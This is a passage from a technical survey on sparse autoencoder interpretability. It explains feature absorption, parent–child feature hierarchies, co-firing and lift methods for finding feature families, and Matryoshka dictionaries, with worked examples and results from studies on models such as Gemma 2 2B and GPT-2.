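2. They found the feature or features that best identified each letter. If adding another feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of an ordinary split. In one dictionary, "L" had split into an uppercase and a lowercase feature.
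3. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's features were silent.
4. On each such word, they estimated how much every active feature contributed to the model's answer. They counted an absorption if one feature had a much larger effect than any other and its decoder direction partly matched the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. This procedure distinguishes absorption from an ordinary split. In an ordinary split, the two "L" features together still cover the letter, so an analyst can label both without losing any of the letter's words. When a word is absorbed, none of the features that appear to represent its letter fire on it.

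The word "short" is one of the clearest cases. In a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 3, the main "starts with S" feature has an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A feature for the word itself fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it adds about the same amount of the S direction. Removing this feature greatly weakened the model's answer, while removing only the part of it outside the S direction hardly changed the answer.

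Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the measure ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent's direction. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that layer, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing features at the word has little effect.

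Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give rates for several kinds of dictionary on the same first-letter task. All of these are for layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same training data and number of tokens:

| Kind of dictionary | Mean absorption |
|---|---|
| Top-k | 11.4% |
| Batch top-k | 19.2% |
| Gated (separate steps decide whether and how strongly a feature fires) | 24.0% |
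| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 26.7% |
| JumpReLU | 55.3% |

The differences may not come from the architectures alone. The two top-k dictionaries explained 99.3% of the variance and the other three explained nearly all of it, so their sparsity probably differed too. Dalili and Mahdavi were also comparing these dictionaries with their own design, which scored 4.6%. First letters are an unusual concept, since every word has one regardless of its meaning. These rates don't show how often a feature for fraud or medical advice would miss its cases.

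Absorption is a reason to keep the pieces together when labeling them. The word "short" starts with S, so the family label should cover the child feature that fires on it, even though the parent doesn't fire there. The parent's own label needs to list such exceptions. An analyst who uses only the parent to detect a concept will miss the absorbed cases, and won't see the problem in the parent's strongest examples.

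### What theory predicts for hierarchies

Dorrell concludes more generally that, under an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that fires only when another one does, unless the two have the same decoder direction.

The argument starts from a condition that every pair of features must meet at an optimum. One feature's activations are shifted to have mean zero, then rescaled so that the value is −1 when the feature is off. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of these values on inputs where the other feature is off. If the two features represent labradors and dogs, "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so its rescaled value on those inputs is always −1 and $\cos\theta$ must be 1. For any other angle, some small change to the activations would lower the loss.

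Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the features mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the "dog" feature with a feature for each breed, while absorption keeps the "dog" feature but it fires only for dogs whose breed has no feature. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one piece covers the remaining cases.

He tested the condition on a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text used for training. He did find violations on French, German and code, and many looked like hierarchies. For example, a feature that normally fires on French loan words was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for words like "as" fired. An analyst who searched for parents and children in French text would have found a family that doesn't exist in the training text. This is a reason to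 look for families in text similar to the training data.

Parents and children can still be found in practice, because the result concerns exact containment in an ideal L1 dictionary. A few inputs where the child fires alone can be enough to satisfy its condition. Top-k dictionaries have a different objective, and Peng and colleagues extracted more than 100,000 parent–child pairs from one.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when a dictionary should keep only the parent. They also call this absorption, but it is nearly the opposite of what happens to "short", since here the children disappear. In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. All of these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose $k$ children are present in one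 input and each active feature costs $\lambda$:

- With one feature per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is $\lambda k$.
- With only a parent feature, the cost is $\lambda$ for the feature plus $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing details.

The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, if $\alpha^2$ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 when two children are present and 0.33 when four are. With only one child present, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. The formula therefore applies to text where several members of a family appear together, such as a list of fruits, but not to the first letter of a single word.

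Direct cost calculations on artificial data matched the formula closely in all 30 settings, but this mainly checks the algebra. Trained top-k dictionaries are a better test. They came close to the predicted transition in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionaries kept a parent feature as well as features for the children's differences.

The test on a real model used Pythia-160m and families from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For each family, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better the dictionary's decoder directions matched the parent than the children. This difference should be smaller in families with a higher estimated threshold. On families set aside for the final test, the correlation between threshold and difference was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. Groups of randomly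 chosen siblings didn't show this pattern.

These correlations are weaker support for the formula than they appear. The estimated threshold used the number of children in the family instead of the number present in an input. The team also developed the measure after its preregistered test had failed, with a correlation of +0.41 when the test required −0.6 or lower. Many other theories would predict a weaker shared direction in families whose members differ more. The results are better evidence that WordNet families are reflected in the dictionary than that the formula explains this.

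Zhang and colleagues also added family directions to the model's activations. The parent direction and the child directions raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount. This supports treating the family as a unit, but not regarding the parent feature as more fundamental than its children.

### One feature with several dimensions

Some concepts may need more than the single direction we have assumed so far. Dalili and Mahdavi point to days, years and colors, which language models seem to arrange in circles. A circle lies in a plane, so no single direction can represent every point on it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to cover the circle with many features, each firing on a short arc.

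The number of features depends on the error allowed. Suppose only one feature can fire on each input, and $N$ directions are evenly spaced around the circle. A point halfway between two neighboring directions has an error of $\sin(\pi/N)$ times the circle's radius. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 features, and keeping it below 5% takes 63. If two features could fire together, three directions could reach every point exactly.

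Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature has $d$ dimensions and size $t$, and at most $k$ decoder directions can represent it on one input, then an error of $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With one direction at a time, halving the error doubles the bound for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere. When $k$ reaches $d$, the exponent is zero and $d$ directions suffice.

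An L1 penalty pushes training toward the wasteful solution even when the compact one is available. The penalty shrinks every activation, so the errors add up when several directions represent a point, whereas a feature aligned with that point introduces only one. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a feature lowers the loss, so the compact solution is unstable. Their proof considers a single multidimensional feature in isolation, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

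They also trained five kinds of ordinary dictionary on an artificial circle, sphere and helix. The dictionaries divided each shape among tens to hundreds of features. This confirms that the problem can arise in cases the L1 proof doesn't cover, though the data had exactly the structure that the theory assumes.

Peng and colleagues point out that one-dimensional features can produce curved shapes in a language model's activations if the features' activations are correlated, so a curved shape doesn't prove that the underlying feature has several dimensions. In their text-embedding dictionaries, small sets of features reproduced curved arrangements of dates and colors.

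If the multidimensional explanation is right for a group, the pieces belong together more closely than under any other explanation. The useful label for the group is the name of the variable, such as "color", and each piece covers a range of its values. Labeling 30 nearly parallel features separately would make one variable look like 30 different concepts.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues return to the idea of a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms. They assume that a model represents any input as a weighted sum of at most $K$ atoms from a very large list. According to their recovery principle, a dictionary with a suitable number of active features finds the most common atoms first, and larger dictionaries find more atoms.

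Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs that contain atom $i$, and number the atoms from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m$ has room for the first $m$ atoms. The theorem guarantees that it recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary, and $C$ is an unknown constant. An atom is therefore safe if it is common compared with all the omitted atoms combined. A version for hierarchies predicts that sufficiently large dictionaries contain features for both parents and children.

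If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1, the sum is about $1/m$, so the theorem guarantees only the first $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 features and 362 for one of 131,072. Simulated dictionaries recovered many more atoms, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

The tests used two text-embedding models from Google and Nvidia, with top-k dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The previous section's figure of about 70% for features at size 4,096 that persist in every larger dictionary came from comparing decoder directions. Comparing activations instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. The largest dictionaries also had about as many broad features as the small ones, plus many narrower ones, whereas splitting alone would have made the broad features disappear.

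Dictionaries trained on different collections of text still shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas the overlap for principal components, the directions of greatest variation, was at most 15%.

The most surprising prediction is that parents lost at middle sizes should return at large ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with words that start with "a", among other hierarchies. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the general "a" feature fired:

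| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At size 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the cases that the general "a" feature missed, as in absorption. Each of their decoder directions contained part of the general "a" direction. At size 131,072, the specific features remained, but the general one fired alongside them.

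Peng and colleagues explain this with a small example family of one parent atom, "pet", and two child atoms, "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, the dictionary learns a mixture, which they call a molecule, that fires for every pet. With room for two, it learns two molecules, "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires for all pets. With room for three, it can learn the parent and both children separately.

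The general "a" feature seems to disappear at middle dictionary sizes mostly because too few features are allowed to fire at once, rather than because of size itself. The number of active features per input also rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the general feature no longer disappeared.

This may explain the combinations in GPT-2. In the dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while dictionary size grew from 3,072 to 98,304. If representing a token in GPT-2 typically takes more than 44 atoms, the molecule account would predict combinations such as "Einstein". Nobody has shown that it does, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in language-model dictionaries across a wide range of L0 values.

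The colored shapes example also assumes that blueness and squareness always appear in the same proportion, since one "blue square" direction can't replace two otherwise. Peng and colleagues instead assume that the strengths of the atoms vary freely, so a single direction would leave an error on most blue squares. How freely strengths vary in a real model is an open question, and the answer may differ between concepts.

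These experiments cover only text-embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name language-model activations as the natural next test. The theory also needs a way to determine the right number of active features in advance, because otherwise its supporters can attribute any remaining absorption to a dictionary that is too small or too sparse.

### Telling the explanations apart

An analyst can often narrow down the explanation for a particular group of features by looking at when they fire and how their decoder directions are arranged.

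| Explanation | Firing pattern | Decoder directions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | One feature fires where a smaller dictionary uses several | Each piece resembles several features in a smaller dictionary | One label for each part, so a piece can join several families |
| Absorption | The parent is silent or weak where the child fires | The child contains some of the parent's direction | A shared label, with exceptions listed for the parent |
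| One multidimensional feature | Neighboring pieces cover adjacent ranges, and may overlap | The whole group lies in a few dimensions | One label for the variable |
| Separate parent and children | The parent fires whenever a child does | The children are close to perpendicular once the parent is separate | A shared label, plus one for each child |
| Unrelated concepts merged by a small dictionary | The pieces fire in unrelated contexts | The pieces have little in common beyond the ancestor | No shared label |

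Counting how often siblings fire together is the easiest check, but it needs enough data. If two features fire independently, each on 0.1% of tokens, they should fire together about 10 times in 10 million tokens, so a count of zero means that they aren't independent. If each fires on 0.01%, the expected count is only 0.1, so a count of zero is likely either way. Even a clear result doesn't show why siblings don't fire together, because combinations, absorption and ordinary exclusive categories all produce this pattern. In text-embedding models, features fire on whole texts instead of single tokens, so "apple" and "pear" features can both fire on one recipe, though they would rarely fire on the same token.

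Checking whether the parent fires on the child's inputs is more informative. If the general concept is clearly present in those inputs but the parent does not fire, absorption is likely. The analyst can confirm it with the two removals that Chanin and colleagues used for "short". Removing the whole child feature should weaken the model's use of the general concept. Removing only the part of the child feature that remains after subtracting the parent's direction should have little effect.

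The analyst can check for a multidimensional feature by computing how many dimensions the group's decoder directions span. If 30 directions lie almost entirely in a plane, they are probably pieces of one feature. If each new direction adds a dimension, they are more likely to be separate concepts that share a component.

Comparing the dictionary with one that has a higher L0 can show whether the sparsity limit caused the split. This doesn't always require new training, since Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of the same size with different L0 values. If the parent feature in the less sparse dictionary fires on the cases it missed in the sparser one, the analyst can use that version of the parent to label the family and keep the narrower features for detail.

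The features in some groups shouldn't share a label. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary from Peng and colleagues fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the largest dictionary, these topics have separate features, related mainly by a shared word. Giving them all the original feature's label would group the films with electrical equipment, so it is worth reading a few examples from each feature before accepting the group.

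## Finding families within one dictionary

Tracing splits takes at least two dictionaries, but an analyst can look for hierarchy in a single one by counting how often features fire together. These counts reveal any narrow feature that fires almost only when a broader one does. The best-known method comes from work on text-embedding models, where two features fire together if they fire on the same document.

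### The co-firing algorithm

O'Neill and colleagues coined the term "feature families" for groups they found in their dictionaries for astrophysics and machine-learning abstracts. Let $n_i$ be the number of inputs on which feature $i$ fires, and $n_{ij}$ the number on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep only features whose labels score at least 0.8 on both F1 and correlation with actual firing.
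2. Count $n_{ij}$ for every pair of features.
3. Divide by a firing count to get $n_{ij}/n_i$, the share of feature $i$'s firings on which $j$ also fires.
4. Drop every link with a value below 0.1.
5. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest links without forming any loops. One way is to add links from strongest to weakest and skip any that would close a loop.
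6. Point each link from the denser feature to the sparser one.
7. Start at each feature with no incoming link and follow the arrows. Everything reached belongs to that feature's family, and the branches are smaller families within it.
8. Remove the parents, rebuild the tree and look again, for three rounds in total. Later rounds found few new families.
9. Treat two families as duplicates if the features they share make up more than 0.6 of all the features in either. Two families of six that share five features have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, so they count as one.

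The first step limits the published results to features that already had good labels. An analyst can skip that step to find families before labeling anything, but the results don't show how well the method works without it. The counting takes little compute, because an input with 64 active features updates only 2,016 pair counts, however large the dictionary is.

The tree keeps the families readable but loses some real links. In the earlier example of three colors and three shapes, each of the nine combined features has two parents, which makes 18 links. A tree that connects all 15 features has only 14 links, so it omits at least four of the real ones.

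### A worked example

Suppose we run a dictionary on 100,000 inputs. A parent feature fires on 1,000 of them. Child A fires on 200, and the parent also fires on 190 of those. Child B has the same counts, and the two children fire together on four inputs.

The two conditional probabilities for the parent and child A are

$$P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child}) = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{child} \mid \text{parent}) = \frac{190}{1{,}000} = 0.19$$

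The child almost never fires without the parent, but the parent usually fires without this child. This asymmetry identifies the parent as the broader feature. For the two siblings, both probabilities are 4/200, or 0.02, so the algorithm drops the link between them and keeps their two links to the parent, which gives a family of three.

The formula in step 3 gives two values for each pair, but the tree needs one, and O'Neill and colleagues don't specify which they use. The choice matters for child features that fire much less often than their parents. If a child fires 80 times, always with the parent, dividing the number of co-occurrences by the child's count gives 1, while dividing by the parent's gives 0.08, which is below the threshold. Dividing by the rarer feature's count seems better because it keeps such children.

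### Dense features and lift

Dividing by the rarer feature's count can make a dense feature look related to features it has nothing to do with. For example, a feature that fires on half of all inputs and is unrelated to this family would fire by chance on about 100 of child A's 200 inputs and 500 of the parent's 1,000. Both ratios are 0.5, five times the threshold.

The tree then adds one link between the dense feature and the family. Since the dense feature fires most often, the arrow points away from it, and it looks like a parent. The same thing happens in every other family, so one unrelated feature can join them all.

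The remedy is to compare co-firing with what chance would produce. If two features fire independently on $N$ inputs, they should fire together about $n_i n_j/N$ times. Lift is the actual count divided by this number:

$$\text{lift}(i,j) = \frac{N\, n_{ij}}{n_i\, n_j}$$

| Pair | Inputs shared | Expected by chance | Share of the rarer feature's firings | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child A | 190 | 2 | 0.95 | 95 |
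| Child A and child B | 4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Dense feature and parent | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Dense feature and child A | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1 |

A minimum lift of 2 removes the dense feature's links and leaves the real ones. It also limits which features can be parents. Lift equals $P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child})$ divided by the parent's density, so it can't exceed one over that density. A parent that fires on half of all inputs has a lift of at most 2, even if it fires on every input where the child fires.

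Lift is useful as an additional filter but can't replace the conditional probability. The two siblings have a lift of 10 although they share only 2% of their firings. The problem is worse when counts are small. Two features that fire 10 times each and share a single input have a lift of 1,000.

### How strong the structure is

O'Neill and colleagues measured the families in three dictionaries for each corpus. The table gives medians, except for the last column.

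| Corpus | Features | Active per abstract | Family size | Parent–child to sibling co-firing | Co-firing within families to outside | Same, weighted by activation | Share of features in clean families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 16 | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.36 |
| | 6,144 | 32 | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 0.31 |
| | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 0.24 |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 16 | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
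| | 6,144 | 32 | 5 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 0.41 |

A typical family has one parent and four to six other features. One astrophysics family, "Machine Learning", includes features for deep learning, Gaussian processes, regression and generative adversarial networks. A family counts as clean if a single label for the whole group scores at least 0.8 on both F1 and correlation. Even in the best case, 59% of features are outside any clean family, so an analyst who reads only family labels would miss most of the dictionary.

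The co-firing ratio in the fifth column is how often parents fire with their children divided by how often siblings fire with each other. In the worked example, it is 190/4, or 47.5. The parent fires five times as often as either child, so density alone would make the ratio 5 even if all three features fired independently. The astrophysics ratios of about 7 to 12 are therefore less impressive than they look, and the computer-science ratios of 1.2 to 3.5 are weak evidence of hierarchy. In the largest computer-science dictionary, siblings fire together almost as often as they fire with their parent.

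In the two smaller dictionaries, features in the same computer-science family still fire with one another seven or eight times as often as with features outside it, a higher ratio than in astrophysics. But weighting co-firing by activation strength lowers the ratio to about 1, so the shared firings may be mostly weak ones. The algorithm also selects features because they fire together, which guarantees part of the excess. Repeating the whole procedure on shuffled data, with each feature's density unchanged, would show how large that part is.

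In both corpora, within-family ratios are much lower in the largest dictionary. Its features are denser on average, which makes chance co-firing about 1.8 times as common, but this explains only part of the drop.

O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether each family was a single multidimensional feature split into pieces. They kept only one family's features in the reconstructions and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In the families they plotted, documents that activated only one of the features fell along a straight line for that feature. The researchers concluded that the families were groups of separate directions rather than slices of a curved shape.

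### Extracting 114,762 parent–child pairs

Peng and colleagues applied stricter rules to a much larger dictionary, with 131,072 features for Google's text-embedding model. They counted firings on about 90 million texts, and a feature counted as firing only if its activation was above 0.05. A pair qualified as parent and child if it met all of these conditions:

- The child fired at least 100 times, the two fired together at least 100 times, and the parent fired more often than the child.
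- The parent fired on at least 70% of the child's inputs, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.
- The child fired on at most 50% of the parent's inputs, so the parent had to be clearly broader.
- The lift was at least 5.

The confidence interval makes the second rule harder to meet for rare features. For the parent and child A in the worked example, the measured share is 0.95 and the lower end of the interval is 0.91, so the pair would qualify easily. The lift rule matters only for fairly dense parents, because any pair that passes the 70% rule has a lift of at least 5 if the parent's density is below 14%. No parent with a density above 20% can reach a lift of 5.

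These rules gave 154,316 pairs, but many skipped generations. If "food" is a parent of "cheese" and "cheese" is a parent of "cheddar", the direct link from "food" to "cheddar" is redundant. Removing such links left 114,762 pairs. Unlike the spanning tree, this procedure lets a feature keep several parents.

The resulting lineages include "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns", and "music" to "jazz" to "John Coltrane". These are easy to follow but give little evidence about the quality of the other pairs, because Peng and colleagues read example texts to choose interpretable branches, and their two diagrams show 64 of the 114,762 links. They describe the diagrams as illustrations, not a complete taxonomy.

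Studies of image models use similar rules. *CFM* (2026) requires a conditional probability of at least 0.75, weighted by activation. Its researchers inspected the results and chose the lowest threshold that avoided spurious children. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs for several kinds of dictionary, after removing features with too many links. For an ordinary top-k dictionary trained on embeddings from the image model CLIP, the graph had 225 parents with about 13 children each. It covered around a third of the features, and fewer than 4% of those were at the third level or deeper.

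In that dictionary, parent features often fired when none of their children did. The children therefore don't cover every case in which the parent fires, so an analyst can't work out what a parent represents from its children alone.

### Prediction or classification

A parent–child link based on co-firing shows only that where the child fires, the parent usually fires too. This can happen because one concept includes the other, as cheese includes cheddar, or because the two tend to appear in the same texts, as jazz and John Coltrane do. A child therefore isn't always a kind of its parent. For example, the food hierarchy of Peng and colleagues contains a feature for the standard sentence about percent daily values on nutrition labels.

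Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tried to measure how common each case is. They used dictionaries for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and linked two features in different layers when the broader one fired on enough of the narrower one's tokens. They then compared the eight tokens that most strongly activated each feature in a pair. They called the link taxonomic if the two lists shared at least four tokens, and predictive otherwise.

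In Pythia-160M, 99.6% of the 916 links among the features that persisted through most of training were predictive, as were 95.2% of the 3,409 other links. One broad feature fires on words that open a sentence, such as "although" and "however". The researchers judged only three of the features beneath it to be true specializations. The others included one for past-tense verbs in narratives, which was linked to the broad feature because of where such verbs tend to occur.

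These percentages probably overstate the case. The parent's list has only eight tokens and each taxonomic child must share four of them, so a parent can have at most two such children unless the children's lists overlap. A "fruit" feature with separate children for apples, pears, plums and grapes would fail the test for at least two of them. The links also run between layers, so they don't directly describe families within one dictionary. The printed formula for lift divides by the child's density an extra time, which would make the required lift of 2 very easy to reach, though this may be a misprint.

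A second study, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), looked within single dictionaries and found more taxonomic links, but only under parents that fired rarely. It examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and defined each feature's parent as the smallest other feature that fired on at least 70% of that feature's tokens. When the parent fired on fewer than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs were a concept and a broader kind, such as the news agency Reuters under "news media". But 87% of children had a parent that fired more widely than that. A parent's firing density is therefore a useful guide to whether a link is taxonomic.

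The same study found that a hierarchy can appear where the data contain none. The researchers trained dictionaries on artificial clusters of points with no parent–child relations. For a cluster near the center, the region where all of its features fired covered 92% to 95% of the neighboring clusters farther out. Coverage in the reverse direction was 70% to 73%. Both figures would pass a 70% threshold because of the clusters' positions in space rather than their meanings.

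An analyst should read a link as "the child predicts the parent" until there is evidence for more. A family under "music" can hold Coltrane, jazz and album titles, and "music" describes where all of them fire, but the label "types of music" would be wrong. An easy way to test a link is to run the counts again on a different kind of text. The link from cheddar to cheese should survive, because cheddar is a cheese whatever the text is about, while a link that depends on two topics appearing together may weaken or vanish. The test isn't conclusive, since the parent feature may behave differently on unfamiliar text.

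The risk of a merely predictive link is higher for text-embedding models because each input is a whole document. Two topics that often appear in the same abstract will look related even if no sentence mentions both.

### Clustering by decoder direction

Another way to find families is to group features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. This can join siblings that never fire together, such as the letter and digit features for base64. Co-firing could connect those two only if the dictionary also contains a parent feature that fires with each of them.

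Clustering features by direction may leave out the parent feature. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes evidence that concepts at the same level of a hierarchy often overlap in direction, while a parent and its child tend to be perpendicular. If a dictionary has this structure, a cluster would contain the siblings without the parent, which is the feature that best describes them.

The siblings may not be close together either. In the dictionary of 131,072 features, Peng and colleagues compared the directions of features for words that start with "a", "ab", "ap" and so on. The median cosine was 0.008, so the features were almost perpendicular and no method that clusters by direction would have grouped them. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the median was 0.14. O'Neill and colleagues found no meaningful clusters in the decoder directions of their own dictionaries, although they had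 found families in the same dictionaries by using co-firing.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) maps the decoder directions of an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of the image model InceptionV1. Related features, such as curve detectors, formed a visible arrangement, but the borders between families were blurred. An analyst could use such a map to explore the features near a known one, but would struggle to divide the whole dictionary into families with it.

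Features can also resemble each other in ways that neither method measures. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each feature of a GPT-2 dictionary by the tokens near its strong activations and by which of those tokens appear close together. Grouping features with similar token patterns produced families for punctuation, particular languages and scripts, and code templates. Clustering by decoder direction did not recover these families. The experiment used a small artificial mix of texts, and the families describe the form of the text more than its subject.

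### Links that absorption hides

Co-firing can be used to find a feature's parent only if the parent fires where the child does. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described, the parent doesn't fire there.

If child A absorbed the parent's firings in the worked example, the parent would fire on 810 inputs instead of 1,000, and the two features would never fire together. The algorithm would therefore treat the features as unrelated. The absence of co-firings wouldn't stand out either, because chance predicts only 1.6 of them.

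How often this happens depends on L0. In the Gemma dictionaries, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the probability of a parent firing on its child's tokens rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as L0 increased. A 70% threshold would miss the link at the lowest L0, and at the highest L0 the features fired so broadly that the link was weak evidence about their meaning. Families are therefore easiest to find at a moderate L0.

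Decoder directions can recover some of the links that absorption hides, because the child takes on part of the parent's direction. If the child combines the parent's direction and its own in equal amounts, its cosine with the parent is 0.71, and its cosine with another such child is 0.5. Without absorption, both would be zero. The similarity can be much weaker in real cases, as it was for the "short" feature. Decoder similarity tends to work when there is absorption and co-firing when there isn't, so it is worth running both.

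In top-k dictionaries, a more direct solution may be to count positive values before the top-k rule is applied. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that an absorbed parent usually still had a positive value at that point, but was cut because other features had higher values. Counting these earlier values should therefore recover many of the lost links. It would also add chance co-firings, so the lift filter would matter more.

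Some of the recovered links would still not be between a parent and a child. In the same study, about half of the tokens that the absorbing features fired on didn't start with the parent's letter. One feature that took over many of the "s" words fired on the fragment "st", including in the middle of a word. Such a feature overlaps with the parent but isn't contained in it, so an analyst should label it separately and record it as a neighbor of the family.

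## Dictionaries trained with a built-in hierarchy

Some researchers train dictionaries in which general and specific features have assigned positions, rather than searching a finished dictionary for feature families that absorption may hide. Matryoshka dictionaries only order features from general to specific, while tree-shaped dictionaries also give specific features a parent.

### Nested prefixes

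Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. Their main dictionaries, for Gemma 2 2B, have 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features also have to work as a dictionary on their own, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all the activations, and the batch top-k rule keeps the largest ones across the whole dictionary.
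2. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector five times, once from each of the four prefixes and once from all the features.
3. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

If $M$ is the set of the five sizes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for dead features. The first 2,048 features count toward all five errors and have to reconstruct every input without help, so they do best by covering whatever is common. The last 34,816 features count toward only one error and can specialize.

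The nested loss also penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, most words that start with S have the activation vector $p$, and "short" has $p + c$. Suppose the parent feature is in the first prefix and the "short" feature is outside it. If the parent fires on "short", the prefix misses only $c$, for a squared error of 1. If the parent doesn't fire, the prefix reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The full dictionary can reconstruct "short" perfectly in both cases. Absorption still reduces the number of active features by one, but it now adds 1 to the loss for every prefix that contains the parent without the child.

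Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka dictionaries with six other designs on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary batch top-k dictionary. These rates aren't comparable with those given earlier for GPT-2, because this version of the measure also counts partial absorption. The Matryoshka dictionary used one feature per letter, while the ordinary one used three.

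The probing test used 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier on only the most relevant feature. Matryoshka dictionaries did better than ordinary batch top-k at every L0 and were the best of all designs when L0 was low. Their label scores were about the same as those of batch top-k.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than the ordinary one, explaining 70% of their variance rather than 72%. At higher L0 values, feeding the reconstructions back into the language model worsened its predictions about equally with both designs. The Matryoshka dictionary took about 50% longer to train than the ordinary one.

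The ordering is closely related to firing density, so a feature's group is a rough guide to how often it fires. In a smaller dictionary of 36,864 features, about 22 of the 32 features active on an average token came from the first group of 2,304, giving that group a mean density of 0.95%. The last group, with 18,432 features, supplied about three, for a mean density of 0.016%. However, a feature that fires often doesn't always represent a general concept.

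### Hedging

The main objection to the nested loss is that it replaces one distortion with another. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how a dictionary that is too small to include a feature mixes part of it into a correlated feature that it does include. This mixing is worst in narrow dictionaries, and every Matryoshka dictionary has a narrow one nested inside it.

A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose "short" makes up a share $q$ of the S words, the parent always has an activation of 1, and its decoder vector is $p + hc$. An undistorted parent has $h = 0$. The first prefix has a squared error of $h^2$ on other S words and $(1-h)^2$ on "short". In the full dictionary, the child feature can supply the missing part of $c$, so only the error of $h^2$ on other words remains. If the prefix's error has weight $w$ and the full dictionary's has weight 1, the total is lowest at

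$$h = \frac{wq}{w + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 0.2$ and equal weights, $h$ is 0.11, so the parent adds a little of the "short" direction to every S word. If four prefixes contain the parent without the child, $w$ is effectively 4 and $h$ rises to 0.17. Lowering $w$ to 0.25 reduces $h$ to 0.05 but also reduces the penalty for absorption to a quarter.

*Feature Hedging* reports that adjusting the weights of the levels gives cleaner features than equal weights do, although some hedging and absorption remain. Bussmann and colleagues tried weights proportional to the number of new features in each group. This harmed the language model's predictions no more than an ordinary dictionary does, but it made absorption worse, so they kept equal weights. In *Feature Hedging*'s experiments, a stronger sparsity penalty never removed the hedging that hierarchical features cause.

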